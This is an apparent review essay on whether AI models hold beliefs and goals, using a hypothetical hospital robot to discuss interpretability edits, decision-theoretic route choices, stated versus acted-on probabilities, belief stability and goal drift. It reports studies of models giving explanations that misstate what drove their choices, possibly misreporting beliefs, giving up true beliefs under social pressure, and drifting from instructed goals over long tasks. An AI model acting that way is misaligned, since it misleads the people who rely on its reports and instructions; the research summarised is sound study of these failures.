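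Editing a model's internal record of a taxi's location can change the turn the model chooses. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied a model trained on simulated taxi rides in Manhattan to predict a taxi's next turn from its starting point, destination and previous turns. They found an internal code for each intersection. When they replaced the code for the taxi's position with the code for an intersection next to the destination, the model chose the turn that would reach the destination from there. This worked in at least one test scene for 99.3% of the intersections they could test.

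They also found a code for the direction from the taxi to its destination, which they call a goal compass. Setting the compass to another direction made the taxi go that way over the next 12 moves. When they removed the compass, the model could still choose legal turns but was much worse at reaching distant destinations. The position code and the compass therefore had different functions, somewhat as a belief about where you are differs from an aim to get somewhere. However, the compass isn't purely a goal, because its direction also depends on where the taxi is.

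This model had learned only taxi routes and couldn't hold a conversation or follow a nurse's instructions, but it shows that a network of the same general kind as a language model can represent its own location and use that to guide its movements. The evidence is much thinner for a language model running a robot. GPT-OSS-20B moved a marker in a text grid, without cameras or motors, and could see the whole grid at every step. Arghal and colleagues also tried hiding parts of the grid, but they left that version out of the main study because the model retraced its steps unnecessarily and headed for known dead ends. Their maps are therefore evidence only about how the model represents things in view, while the robot has to remember a drawer at the other end of the ward.

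### Could behaviour settle the question?

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that methods like probing are too fragile to identify beliefs unless researchers ground them in behaviour across many situations. They point out that a probe tests only for the concepts its designers chose. In the board game Othello, for example, researchers got very different results when they tested for "black" and "white" squares than when they tested for "mine" and "yours".

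Their main worry is that a probe can't rule out states that resemble beliefs. One is acceptance, which means treating something as true for a practical purpose without necessarily believing it. A nurse who thinks the pills will probably arrive on time may still plan her shift as though they will be late, because a missed dose would be serious. Her plan depends on the stakes, but only evidence should change her belief. Likewise, a state in the robot's model could represent the pills as being in the second drawer, fit with the model's other states and guide the robot's actions, yet still be an acceptance. To distinguish the two, an experimenter would have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and see which changed the robot's behaviour.

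Friedman and Duede draw a parallel with neuroscience. Biologists first observe birds flapping their wings and can then ask how feathers contribute; nobody would discover flight by studying an isolated ostrich feather. Friedman and Duede recommend what philosophers of science call severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. Such a test might require the robot to find the pills after they have been moved, when the drawer has a misleading label and a nurse words the request differently, rather than just fetch them from their usual place.

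The argument is convincing about probes used alone, and the grid-world study illustrates it well. Researchers had to know which moves the model made to notice that the decoded map predicted them less well than the real grid did. Herrmann and Levinstein's reason for examining a language model's internal states is that it gives us little behaviour to judge it by, since they argue that it only produces text and can't collect on a bet. That reason is weaker for a robot than for a chatbot, because a robot can open drawers, choose corridors and ask for help.

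But behaviour can mislead too, by making a model seem not to have learned something it has. The researchers who first built the taxi model reconstructed a street map from its routes, found many impossible streets, and concluded that the model was very far from having learned the real map. Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate map inside the same model. In a demanding test, the model made an illegal move on 8.5% of rides because the signal for its current position became weak and the codes for other intersections interfered. Strengthening the correct signal, or removing the interference, made illegal moves much less likely.

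Friedman and Duede accept that research on models' internals is worth pursuing, though they don't think it will provide the largest part of the explanation. For the hospital robot, a single experiment could provide both kinds of evidence. An engineer would let the robot see the pills in the second drawer, then edit the model's internal representation of their location to the third drawer, leaving the prompt and memory file unchanged. If the robot then went to the third drawer to fetch the pills, and also named that drawer when a nurse asked where they were, the same internal state would be guiding both its movements and its answers. The engineer would also make an unrelated edit of the same size to check whether any disturbance could have had that effect.

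## What does its choice between a safe and a risky route reveal?

Companies rarely publish the weights of their most capable models, so a hospital usually couldn't edit the internal states of the model that runs its robot. But anyone on the ward can see which corridor the robot takes. That choice depends on both what the robot believes about the trolley and what it is trying to achieve, and a well-planned series of choices can help tell the two apart.

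### Expected utility in two corridors

Suppose the long corridor always takes 10 minutes. The short one takes 4 minutes if it is clear and 20 if the trolley is blocking it, because the robot then has to turn back and go the long way round. The robot assigns probability p to the short corridor being blocked.

Decision theorists analyse such choices by giving every outcome a utility, a number for how good the outcome is in light of the agent's goals. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are:

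expected utility of an option = sum of (probability of each outcome × utility of that outcome)

According to the theory, a rational agent takes the option with the highest expected utility. If the robot only has to keep its average delivery time low, every extra minute is equally bad, so the best option is the one with the shortest expected time. For the short corridor, the expected time in minutes is

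4 × (1 − p) + 20 × p = 4 + 16p

This is less than 10 when p is below 6/16, or 0.375.

A deadline can change which route is better. Suppose the pills are useless after 12 minutes, so delivering them on time has a utility of 1 and delivering them late has a utility of 0. The robot will always be on time if it takes the long corridor, but will be on time with probability 1 − p if it takes the short one. The long corridor is better for any p above zero, even though the short one would usually be six minutes faster. If the deadline is 8 minutes, the long corridor always takes too long, so the robot should take the short one even if it is 90% sure that the trolley is there.

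### Why one trip isn't enough

Two robots might both take the long corridor. Robot A thinks there is a 50% chance of a blockage and cares only about average time, so the short corridor has an expected time of 12 minutes. Robot B thinks the chance is only 20%, but it treats any arrival after 12 minutes as if it had taken 24 minutes longer. With that penalty included, robot B's expected time for the short corridor is also 4 + (16 × 0.2) + (24 × 0.2) = 12 minutes.

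A nurse who sees only the trip can't tell these robots apart. But if she tells both that lateness doesn't matter today, robot B should switch to the short corridor, while robot A should keep taking the same route.

The robot might also choose a corridor for a reason unrelated to time. Something in that corridor might attract it, as a useless key attracted the language model that Arghal and colleagues tested in a grid.

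### Changing the evidence and the deadline separately

A better experiment would keep the goal fixed and vary the evidence. The experimenter could tell the robot to keep the average delivery time low and give it a log showing on which of the last 20 mornings the trolley blocked the short corridor. The experimenter would raise the number of blocked mornings in the log from 0 to 20 and repeat each trial several times, because a language model's output can vary. If the robot takes the share of blocked mornings as the probability that the short corridor is blocked, it should switch to the long corridor when the number rises from 7 to 8, because the probability then passes 0.375.

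The experimenter would then keep the evidence fixed, say at 4 blocked mornings out of 20, and vary the deadline. The robot should take the short corridor with no deadline, the long one with a 12-minute deadline, and the short one with an 8-minute deadline. When asked, it should put the chance of a blockage at about 20% in all three cases. If it gives a lower number under a deadline, its goal has influenced its estimate, and the estimate looks more like the acceptances Friedman and Duede describe than like a belief.

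Finally, the experimenter would compare the switch point with the probability of a blockage that the robot states at that point. The experimenter should ask for this probability in a separate conversation, so that the answer can't influence the choice. Suppose the robot switches corridors when it says the chance of a blockage is 20%, although its instructions imply that it should switch at 37.5%. It may be treating a late arrival as if it took 14 minutes longer, since 6/(16 + 14) = 0.2. Or its choices may depend on a higher estimate than the one it reports.

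Another pair of corridors can help decide between these explanations. If the safe one takes 7 minutes and the risky one takes 4 or 10, no delivery takes more than 12 minutes, so the robot should switch when p reaches 0.5, however much weight it gives to being late. If it still switches when it states a much lower probability, its choices probably don't depend on the number it states. But the robot might instead dislike unpredictable journey times in general, so the experimenter would need to try several pairs before drawing a conclusion.

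### The value of looking first

Now suppose the robot can spend 1 minute checking the short corridor before it commits itself. If the corridor is clear, the whole trip takes 5 minutes. If the trolley is there, the robot takes the long corridor and the trip takes 11. The expected time is

1 + 4 × (1 − p) + 10 × p = 5 + 6p

At p = 0.5, this is 8 minutes, compared with 10 for the robot's best option without looking. The table gives expected times in minutes for other probabilities.

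| Probability of a blockage | Long corridor | Short corridor | Look first | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 4.8 | 5.3 | Short corridor |
| 0.2 | 10 | 7.2 | 6.2 | Look first |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12 | 8 | Look first |
| 0.9 | 10 | 18.4 | 10.4 | Long corridor |

Looking is worth a minute when p is between 0.1 and about 0.83. Outside that range, the robot is sure enough of the answer that looking would waste time on average. A robot that looks when the log shows 10 blocked mornings but not when it shows one or 19 is responding to its own uncertainty, whereas one that always looks may just be following a routine.

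The deadline matters here too. With 12 minutes to spare, the robot can look and still be certain to arrive on time. With only 8 minutes, looking doesn't improve the chance of success, because if the trolley is there, the robot will be late whether or not it has checked.

If the robot fails to look when it should, it may be overconfident about the corridor, or it may overestimate the drawbacks of looking. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, describe the same ambiguity in medical systems that don't ask patients enough follow-up questions. Such a system may be too sure of its diagnosis or too reluctant to burden the patient, and its developers would need a different remedy for each problem. They can tell which problem it has only if the system bases its decisions on the probability it states.

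### Do stated probabilities guide choices?

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) reports an experiment much like the corridor experiment, but without a robot. Models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result, with 500 cases of each kind. For every case, the researchers asked each model 16 questions, three about how likely something was and 13 that called for a decision.

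They then tested whether a single number could predict all the answers. The number, z, stands for the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

logit(probability of acting) = a + b × logit(z)

where logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x). The model switches from not acting to acting where the right-hand side is zero, and b measures how sharp the switch is. Suppose a robot's switch point is 0.375 and it thinks a blockage is 50% likely. If b is 4, it will take the long corridor about 89% of the time, but if b is 1, it will do so only about 63% of the time.

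For the most capable models, one number, z, predicted the answers well. The researchers inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to rank cases by how the model would answer other questions. The rankings put about 80% to 95% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. For the best models, a single stated probability predicted the other answers more than 90% as well as all the remaining answers together did.

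The decisions included three versions of the same problem. In one, the instruction was to act if the probability was above a third. In another, missing a real case was described as twice as bad as a false alarm. The third was a bet that won two points if the event occurred and lost one if it didn't. An agent that maximises its average score should switch at one third in all three. The corridors allow a similar check. Taking the short corridor when it is blocked wastes 10 minutes, and taking the long one when the short one is clear wastes 6. An instruction that gave only those delays should therefore make the robot switch to the long corridor when the probability of a blockage reaches 6/(6 + 10), which is again 0.375.

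Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models' switch points varied between versions, and that these models often needed a higher probability before they would bet. They don't call this irrational, because an agent that dislikes losing might do the same. The strongest model they plotted, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the correct switch points, and the wording made little difference to it. Smolin and Wilder conclude that it is useful to describe even weaker models as having degrees of belief, although the models may not hold them as probabilities.

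Yamin and colleagues tested whether a model's decisions contain information that its stated probabilities leave out. Suppose the robot puts the chance of a blockage at 30% on 100 mornings, but takes the long corridor on some of them. If the trolley is in the way more often on those mornings than on the others, something in the robot registered a difference that its stated probability didn't reflect. The researchers asked GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout for the probability of an illness, and separately asked whether they would diagnose it, rule it out or decline to decide. The test didn't require any assumption about how bad the models considered each kind of mistake.

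In all 16 combinations of model and medical task, the model's decision gave some information about whether the patient was ill beyond the probability it stated, though usually not much. Using the decision along with the stated probability reduced errors in predicting the illness by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the other models. The models' choices also generally shifted in the right direction as the stated probability rose, with one clear exception. Even a perfect result would have shown only that a model acted like a rational agent with the belief it reported, since a sufficiently sophisticated model could deliberately misreport its beliefs.

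A robot's probability can guide its choices fairly well and still be inconsistent with its other probabilities. A robot might give a 40% chance that the corridor is blocked and a 70% chance that it is clear. Someone could then offer it a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that looked fair by those numbers but lost money whatever happened. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) asked GPT-OSS-120B for 14 related forecasts about a stock's price, for each of 100 combinations of stock and day. For 48 of the combinations, a gambler could have made a sure profit of at least 0.1% of the total stake. The profits were small, but rounding alone couldn't explain them.

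Together, these results suggest that a robot's stated probability will help predict its choices if it runs on a strong model. They are less informative about probabilities based on camera images, because the models received their evidence as text. Zhang, Huang and colleagues found that models can lose a lot of information when they have to get it from images.

### Is the reason it gives the real one?

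The robot could also explain its choice: "I took the long corridor because a trolley might have been in the way." In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested whether language models' explanations of this kind are true. They had GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning, choose between two options and name the feature that mattered most. In one set of problems, the options were drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, patient adherence, safety and durability. Each drug was better than the other in at least one respect, so neither was the obvious choice.

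The researchers fitted a simple formula to each model's choices on 400 problems:

logit(probability of choosing A) = constant + sum of (weight of each feature × A's advantage on that feature)

A's advantage on a feature is negative if B is better on that feature. The weights measure how much each feature influenced the model's choices in general. Multiplying a feature's weight by A's advantage on it in a particular problem gives the feature's contribution to that choice. The researchers called the largest contribution in favour of the predicted option the "driver".

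The formula correctly predicted 80.4% of choices on 100 new problems, so the models weren't choosing at random. But the feature that a model named as most important was the one that most influenced its choices only 61.0% of the time. Some of these mismatches occurred when two features mattered almost equally. Models named a different feature in 42.0% of cases when the top two were closest, but in only 11.0% when the top feature was furthest ahead of the others.

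A fitted formula identifies the driver, so a mismatch could also mean that the formula was wrong and the model was right. Freedman and Toni checked this by removing features from 314 problems where the formula and the model disagreed. Removing the driver changed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, while removing the feature the model had named changed it 36.0% of the time. The named feature had some influence, but usually less than the driver.

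They describe the models as having "superficial beliefs" in Schwitzgebel's sense, but only weak ones about the decision at hand. Their evidence is about priorities, such as how much safety matters compared with efficacy, and these are as much like desires as beliefs. The tests also used artificial problems and fairly small models, and a stronger model might give more accurate reasons.

A hospital could check its robot's explanation in the same way. If the robot says it avoided the short corridor because of the trolley, an engineer can remove the trolley from the robot's records and rerun the choice. If the robot still takes the long corridor, the engineer can try removing other things, such as a note that the short corridor has a wet floor.

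### Are some models more cautious than others?

A robot that takes the long corridor may have misjudged the risk, or it may be unwilling to accept it. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*. They had six language models and 100 people steer a simulated drone through hidden winds, judge how urgently patients needed treatment, and invest money. They also asked for a danger rating from 0 to 100 and compared it with the decision. They sorted the decisions into five levels, from most cautious to most aggressive, and estimated which level each model would choose at every danger rating. They counted a model as more willing to take risks if it chose bolder actions than others at the same ratings.

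Five of the six models ranked in the same order from most cautious to most aggressive on all three tasks. The exception was Grok 4, which was the most aggressive with the drone and the most cautious on the other two tasks. Given similar danger ratings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same level of risk almost every time, while Grok 4 did so only 66% of the time when judging patients. The models varied less in their attitude to risk than the people did. All six models now have successors, so the order may not apply to current models.

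The drone results are the most relevant to a robot, but they have a serious weakness. The models rated the danger after the flight, when they could review what had happened, so their ratings may reflect how the flight went rather than what they thought while steering. The measure of caution compared up-and-down moves, which counted as corrections for the wind, with moves towards the goal. A model that failed to notice the wind would make few corrections and so score as bold.

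The ratings are also a problem in all three tasks, because a rating of 60 may not mean the same thing from two different models. A model that tends to give high numbers will seem to take great risks when it is only using the scale differently. The corridor experiment can avoid this problem by using a log of blocked mornings, since "8 out of 20" means the same for every robot.

Poker provides a larger sample of risky choices. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play no-limit Texas Hold'em in 30 sessions of 100 hands, at first against copies of themselves. GPT-5.4 voluntarily entered about 45% of hands. A more cautious group, which included Gemini 3.1 Pro, entered about 18% to 23%. When the models played one another, GPT-5.4 became bolder and Gemini more cautious, while the other four didn't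 change significantly.

The researchers then increased the cost of playing a hand. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its play the most overall, mainly by entering fewer hands. GPT-5.4 mainly raised less often, and Gemini hardly changed. When a single player had fewer chips than the rest, most models became more cautious. That may be sensible in poker, but a robot with only 8 minutes to deliver the pills should take more risk, because the safe corridor is certain to fail.

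These differences are large and consistent, but they could come from either beliefs or goals. A model that folds most of its hands may underestimate its chance of winning, or it may put great weight on not losing chips. Rong and colleagues measured only how the models played. To tell the two explanations apart, they would also have needed to get the models' estimates of their chances and to check that those estimates guided the play.

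### Choosing a route around hazards

Research on robot navigation has mostly aimed to make routes safer, without separating belief from goal. *Before We Trust Them* (2026) tested language and vision-language models on navigation problems and found that they sometimes made unsafe choices when the prompt contained a conflicting goal. Some newer models were no safer than older ones given the same prompt. The study recommends using such models to assist with a robot's reasoning, not to make decisions alone. If a model recognises a hazard and still chooses the dangerous route, better information about the hazard may not help, because the problem may be how much weight the model gives to safety.

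A model can also be too cautious. In *Language as Cost* (2025), a vision-language model anticipates hazards in a scene and marks them on the robot's map. The penalty for travelling is highest near a hazard and falls with distance, so the robot tends to keep away. *Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026) objects that such models draw on general common sense and flag everything that might be dangerous, so the robot often detours around things that pose no threat to it. A puddle that could make a nurse slip, for example, might be harmless to a heavy robot on rubber wheels.

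*Language as Cost* points out that a robot which learns about danger only from experience has to run into each hazard before it can avoid it. A hospital would presumably accept some needless detours to prevent a first collision with a patient. How many it should accept depends on what the hospital values, and can't be determined from camera images.

In *Sentinel* (2026), the vision-language model has a more limited role. A mapping tool proposes a route, and the system checks whether it crosses any known danger zone. The system prompts the model to draw a detour on an aerial view only if it does. If the model repeatedly fails, the system goes back to the original route and removes the points inside the danger zone.

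### Which part of the system has the goal?

In *Digital Twin-Guided Robot Path Planning* (Amani and Akhavian, 2025), the language model only rates how dangerous things are, and a separate algorithm plans the robot's route. The robot is a simulated wheeled vehicle on a construction site, with a digital building plan that lists the obstacles. When a worker sends a message, GPT-3.5-Turbo reads it and gives each obstacle a danger score from 0 to 1.

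The system doesn't take the score at face value. It starts with an even estimate of 0.5 for every obstacle and treats the score as if it were the result of N observations. After one message, the estimate is

danger = (1 + N × score) / (2 + N)

If N is 5, a score of 0.8 produces an estimate of 5/7, or about 0.71. Even a score of 1 raises the estimate only to about 0.86, so one overconfident answer can't bring it to certainty. Later messages add more observations. Engineers choose N, and they set it higher if they trust the language model more.

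The planner then searches for the route with the lowest total cost:

cost of a route = distance + γ × danger along the way

The danger from each obstacle falls quickly with distance. The engineers also choose the weight γ, which determines how far out of its way the robot will go to avoid that danger.

Changing one word in the message's description of the work zone, from "empty" to "busy", changed the robot's route. The estimated danger of the workstations rose from 0.21 to 0.86, and the path lengthened from 5.07 to 7.00 units. The robot's smallest distance from an obstacle increased from about 14 to 48 centimetres. With no danger scores, the path was 4.91 units long.

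Amani and Akhavian argue that even if the language model produces false information, the system will do no worse than a standard route planner. That is true if the danger scores have no effect, but a false report of danger on one side of the room could push the robot towards a real hazard on the other. They acknowledge that when only one corridor is free of collisions, no danger score can change the route. The robot's path would then reveal nothing about its estimate of the danger, because it had no alternative.

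The division of labour makes the goal easier to locate. By Andreas's test, a desire predicts the system's actions but is independent of its observations. The destination and γ pass this test, and both belong to the planner. If engineers replaced GPT-3.5-Turbo with another model, the robot would still head for the same place, though perhaps by another route. If they changed the destination, it would go somewhere else even if every danger score stayed the same.

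The language model supplies evidence for something like a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that having beliefs and desires requires robust dispositions to act as well as representations of the world. In this robot, the language model has no such dispositions of its own because it only returns scores. The robot as a whole has them, so in the functional sense the belief and the goal belong to the robot. They are rather thin, since the planner can use a danger estimate only to draw a route.

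The danger score can reflect both what the robot believes will happen and what it should value. A welding station may score highly because the robot is likely to hit it or because hitting it would be very bad. It would be cleaner to ask the language model only how likely a collision is and let the engineers decide how bad each kind would be.

Suppose a nurse tells a hospital robot with this design that the patient needs the pills within 8 minutes. The planner has no term for deadlines, so the message can affect the route only by changing the danger scores. If the language model responds by giving the short corridor a lower score, the robot may take the correct corridor for the wrong reason, because the patient's need has lowered its estimate of the danger. The engineers could prevent this by having urgent messages lower γ instead of the danger scores.

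## How stable are its beliefs and goals?

The corridor experiments assume that the robot has a single estimate of the risk and will report it whenever asked. But suppose it names the second drawer when a nurse asks "Where are the pills?" and the fourth when she asks "Which drawer has the pills in it?" Neither answer helps her predict which drawer it will go to, because she doesn't know which wording, if either, resembles the robot's situation when it sets off. Saying that the robot has a belief helps with prediction only if the belief stays the same when something irrelevant to its truth changes, such as the wording of a question.

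### Stable or stubborn

A robot can also be too steady. If an engineer had programmed it to say "second drawer" whatever happened, its answers would be consistent, but we could learn nothing about the pills from them. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, point out that over a long interaction some information should change a model's beliefs and some should not. So whether a change is a fault depends on whether the model has received relevant evidence.

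| | The belief changes | The belief stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant evidence has arrived | Updating, if the change is in the right direction | Inertia: the robot keeps naming a drawer that it has found empty |
| No relevant evidence has arrived | Wobble: the robot names another drawer because the question has new wording | Stability |

A robot might change its answers without good reason or keep them despite new evidence. These are opposite faults, and a crude fix for one can make the other worse. Training a robot to stand by its answers will reduce the first fault, but the robot may then keep saying that a cup is in a drawer after seeing that the drawer is empty.

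A person who insists that the robot is wrong is harder to place in the table, because what people say is usually some evidence. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that the pills are in the second drawer, a nurse says they aren't, and nurses are right about such things 80% of the time. The robot should now be about 83% sure, since 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, and 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.04) ≈ 0.83. If she repeats this twice without having looked, the robot should stay 83% sure, because she has added no evidence. A robot that counted each repetition as an independent report would be only 23% sure after the third.

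### A stability test for the hospital robot

An experimenter could let the robot watch a nurse put the pills in the second drawer, then save a copy of its memory. Restoring that copy before every trial would prevent one answer from influencing the next. The experimenter would then ask where the pills are under different conditions:

- in several wordings, including "Is it true that the pills are in the fourth drawer?"
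- before and after questions about other objects, with the drawers listed in a different order
- after an hour's delay
- after an unrelated task, such as delivering linen
- after a visitor who hasn't looked in the cabinet has told the robot several times that it is wrong.

In half the trials, the experimenter would send the robot to fetch the pills instead of asking. In some trials, the nurse should also move the pills in front of the robot, as in the moved-pills test.

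A simple measure of stability is the share of pairs of trials that agree. If the robot names the second drawer eight times out of ten and the fourth drawer twice, 29 of the 45 possible pairs match, which is 64%. Language models' answers often vary at random, so the experimenter also needs to repeat one question in identical words. If those repeats agree 98% of the time and the reworded questions only 64%, the change in wording causes most of the disagreement. The experimenter should also compare each answer with each trip, because a robot that always names the second drawer and always goes to the fourth would score 100% for both its answers and its trips, but zero for the match between them.

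A robot that gives in to the visitor may have changed its belief, or it may only be humouring him. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses follow-up questions to test whether a model believes a false claim it has made. The researchers ask something that the model should answer differently depending on whether it believes the claim, then classify the reply as consistent with belief, inconsistent, hedged or incoherent. They could ask the robot which drawer the nurse needs to unlock.

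The test of the goal has the same structure. The robot has an order to take the pills to bed six, and on the way it meets possible distractions that give it no reason to stop, such as a crooked row of chairs or an old note in its log about mopping. The test measures how often the robot reaches the bedside and how much time it spends on anything else. In other trials, the nurse in charge cancels the order, and the robot fails if it carries on.

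### Rewording and rethinking

In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave Schwitzgebel contradictory answers about the periodic table, but by 2026 the strongest models were coherent enough for Smolin and Wilder to predict their answers from a single number. Adding a second number did not detectably improve the predictions, though it might have if a model placed bets using one belief and answered direct questions using another.

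Models can still contradict themselves. According to The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude uses one mechanism for the fact that bananas are yellow and a separate one to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. If a robot's model works like this, it could give conflicting answers to "Where are the pills?" and "Is it true that the pills are in the second drawer?", so the test should include both questions.

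A model's reasoning can also change its answer, even when the wording of the question stays the same. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about 30 cases of each kind, such as whether a player was the werewolf. For each case, each model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning and gave five probabilities after each one. About half the variation in a model's probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them.

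Neither model is among the strongest, but the result matters for any robot that reasons from scratch for each decision. From the same log of blocked mornings, it could conclude at nine o'clock that the chance of a blockage was 30%, and five minutes later that it was 45%. The threshold for switching corridors was 37.5%, so the robot would change its route even though nothing had happened on the ward. Saving the first conclusion and reusing it would make the robot more consistent, but if that conclusion was wrong, the robot would keep acting on it.

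### When should a belief be expected to change?

Beliefs can change a great deal without wobbling, provided that the changes aren't predictable in advance. Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected future value, given what is known now, equals its present value. For a belief, the condition is

expected future belief = present belief

Consider again the robot that is 90% sure of the second drawer and has a camera that misses the pills 20% of the time. Before it opens the drawer, it can work out what might happen. With probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, it will see the pills and become certain. With probability 0.28, it won't see them, and its confidence will fall to about 0.643. The average is

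0.72 × 1 + 0.28 × 0.643 ≈ 0.9

which is how sure it was to begin with. If it could foresee that looking would leave it 95% sure on average, it would already have reason to be 95% sure. The condition applies to a fixed claim, such as where the pills are at nine o'clock. A robot can reasonably expect to be less sure by evening of where they are then.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested the condition on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They had each model answer the same multiple-choice question many times in one continuous text, so its earlier answers stayed in the prompt but it received no new information about the question. With only a few options, they could read the model's exact probabilities after every answer.

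In the main example, Llama's average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The early shift violates the martingale condition. The model may still violate it after that, because upward drift in some runs and downward drift in others could cancel out in the average.

Answering repeatedly also made Llama less accurate. On a set of common-sense questions, it was right 78% of the time when the researchers asked in the usual way, but 50% when they counted its most frequent answer in a series of repeated answers. Accuracy returned to 78% when they started each series with five answers that the model had given independently. A hospital robot could have a similar problem if ten nurses asked about the pills and its log kept every reply. The robot's replies aren't evidence about the drawer, so the log should keep them separate from what the camera has recorded.

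A robot that gave the second drawer a probability of 90% for ever would satisfy the condition. The condition can therefore detect predictable changes in a belief, but not a failure to update it, and it doesn't test whether the belief is true. Kim and colleagues likewise found that reducing the drift didn't always bring a model's confidence closer to its accuracy.

### What a long record does to a belief

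A robot's prompt fills with text during a shift, most of it irrelevant to the pills. Questions with right answers make it hard to measure how this text affects a belief, because a model may change its answer simply by making a mistake. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions on which any option is correct and testing whether the model's belief stayed consistent as the text grew. A hospital version of the test could let the robot store the pills in any of four empty drawers, then check whether it still treats the drawer it picked as the right one after pages of further notes.

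Size alone didn't make models more consistent. Further training on computer code and mathematics helped, but the models with that training also made more logical errors. Tsujimura and colleagues take this to mean that a model's beliefs can be consistent even when its surface reasoning isn't, and vice versa.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions on moral, safety and political questions, then asked again after an activity that added text to the prompt, such as debating or reading. They also tested the models' behaviour with tasks in which the choice of tool implied a position. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and its behaviour in 40.6%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 24.9% and 40.0%. Reading had less effect. After reading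 long texts, GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its stated political positions and Grok 4 changed 27.2%.

A debate may contain good arguments, so some of these changes could be reasonable updates. The reading experiment is better evidence of instability. When Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences most relevant to each political question, the shifts did not consistently shrink. The models seem to have been influenced by the general slant of a text rather than its evidence on the question.

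In the persuasion tests, the models' stated positions changed early in the conversation, while their behaviour kept changing as the conversation continued. An experimenter who only asked a robot questions could conclude that its beliefs had settled even though its actions were still changing. The tests covered questions of value and policy, on which models may be easier to persuade than on factual matters such as what is in a drawer. The tests also used models that all now have successors.

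### Can someone talk it out of what it knows?

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to change beliefs that ought to be much harder to shift. They call a belief core if many other beliefs depend on it. A nurse may be certain that she had toast for breakfast, but that belief isn't core, because she would have little else to revise if it were wrong. Her belief that 2 + 2 = 4 is core, because if it were wrong she would have to rethink every dose she had ever measured.

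They chose a false statement from each of five fields: the Earth is flat, the Moon landing was fake, Barcelona is the capital of Spain, evolution is false, and 2 + 2 = 5. A model would reject the statement, and the researchers would then press it without offering any evidence on the subject. They used four kinds of pressure:

- appeals to friendship or trust
- arguments that a model trained on data can't really know anything
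- attempts to turn the model's small concessions into larger ones
- criticism of the way it was arguing.

A model gave way if it endorsed the false statement or openly suspended judgement. Merely admitting that it wasn't certain did not count.

All eight models tested in autumn 2025 gave way, typically within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship or trust were enough to sway each one. Some accepted that Barcelona was the capital because friends should trust each other. In February 2026, the researchers tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Several rejected the appeals to friendship, pointed out the contradictions the researchers were trying to create, and held their position even when the user threatened to end the conversation. They still gave way to longer sequences of sceptical arguments and criticism of their reasoning.

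The improvement within a few months is substantial, but its size is uncertain. Sokol and colleagues ran each test five times and counted it as a failure if the model gave way even once, so their results don't show how often models give way. They also looked for arguments that would work. Some models may have been playing along, although the researchers told them not to and excluded answers that were openly hypothetical.

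The models kept their belief while they could answer the arguments against it, and gave it up when they ran out of replies. A person who can't answer a sceptic can still say, "I don't know what's wrong with your argument, but the Earth is round." None of the models did this when it gave up its belief. Sokol and colleagues expect that people would more often admit they had no answer and keep the belief, but they haven't tested any people.

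The robot's belief about where the pills are isn't a core one, and the robot should give it up readily when it finds the drawer empty. But that belief depends on more central ones, such as that pills don't move by themselves and that the camera is usually right. If a visitor could argue the robot out of trusting its camera, the robot would have no way to settle where anything was. The sceptical arguments should also be weaker against a robot, because many of them rely on the claim that the model can't check what it learned in training, and a robot can check what is in a drawer by opening it.

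### Keeping a goal through a long job

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its instructions over time. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tracked it over records of more than 100,000 tokens. Every agent they tested tended to drift more when it had to adapt over a long period and messages pushed it towards a competing goal.

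Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the work with newer models. In a simulated investment fund, the model's instructions were to maximise profit, while emails urged it to protect the environment. No stock served both aims. The researchers scored drift at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget

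A model scores 0 if it puts its whole budget in the right stocks, 1 if it puts it all in the wrong ones, and 0.2 if it puts 80% in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones.

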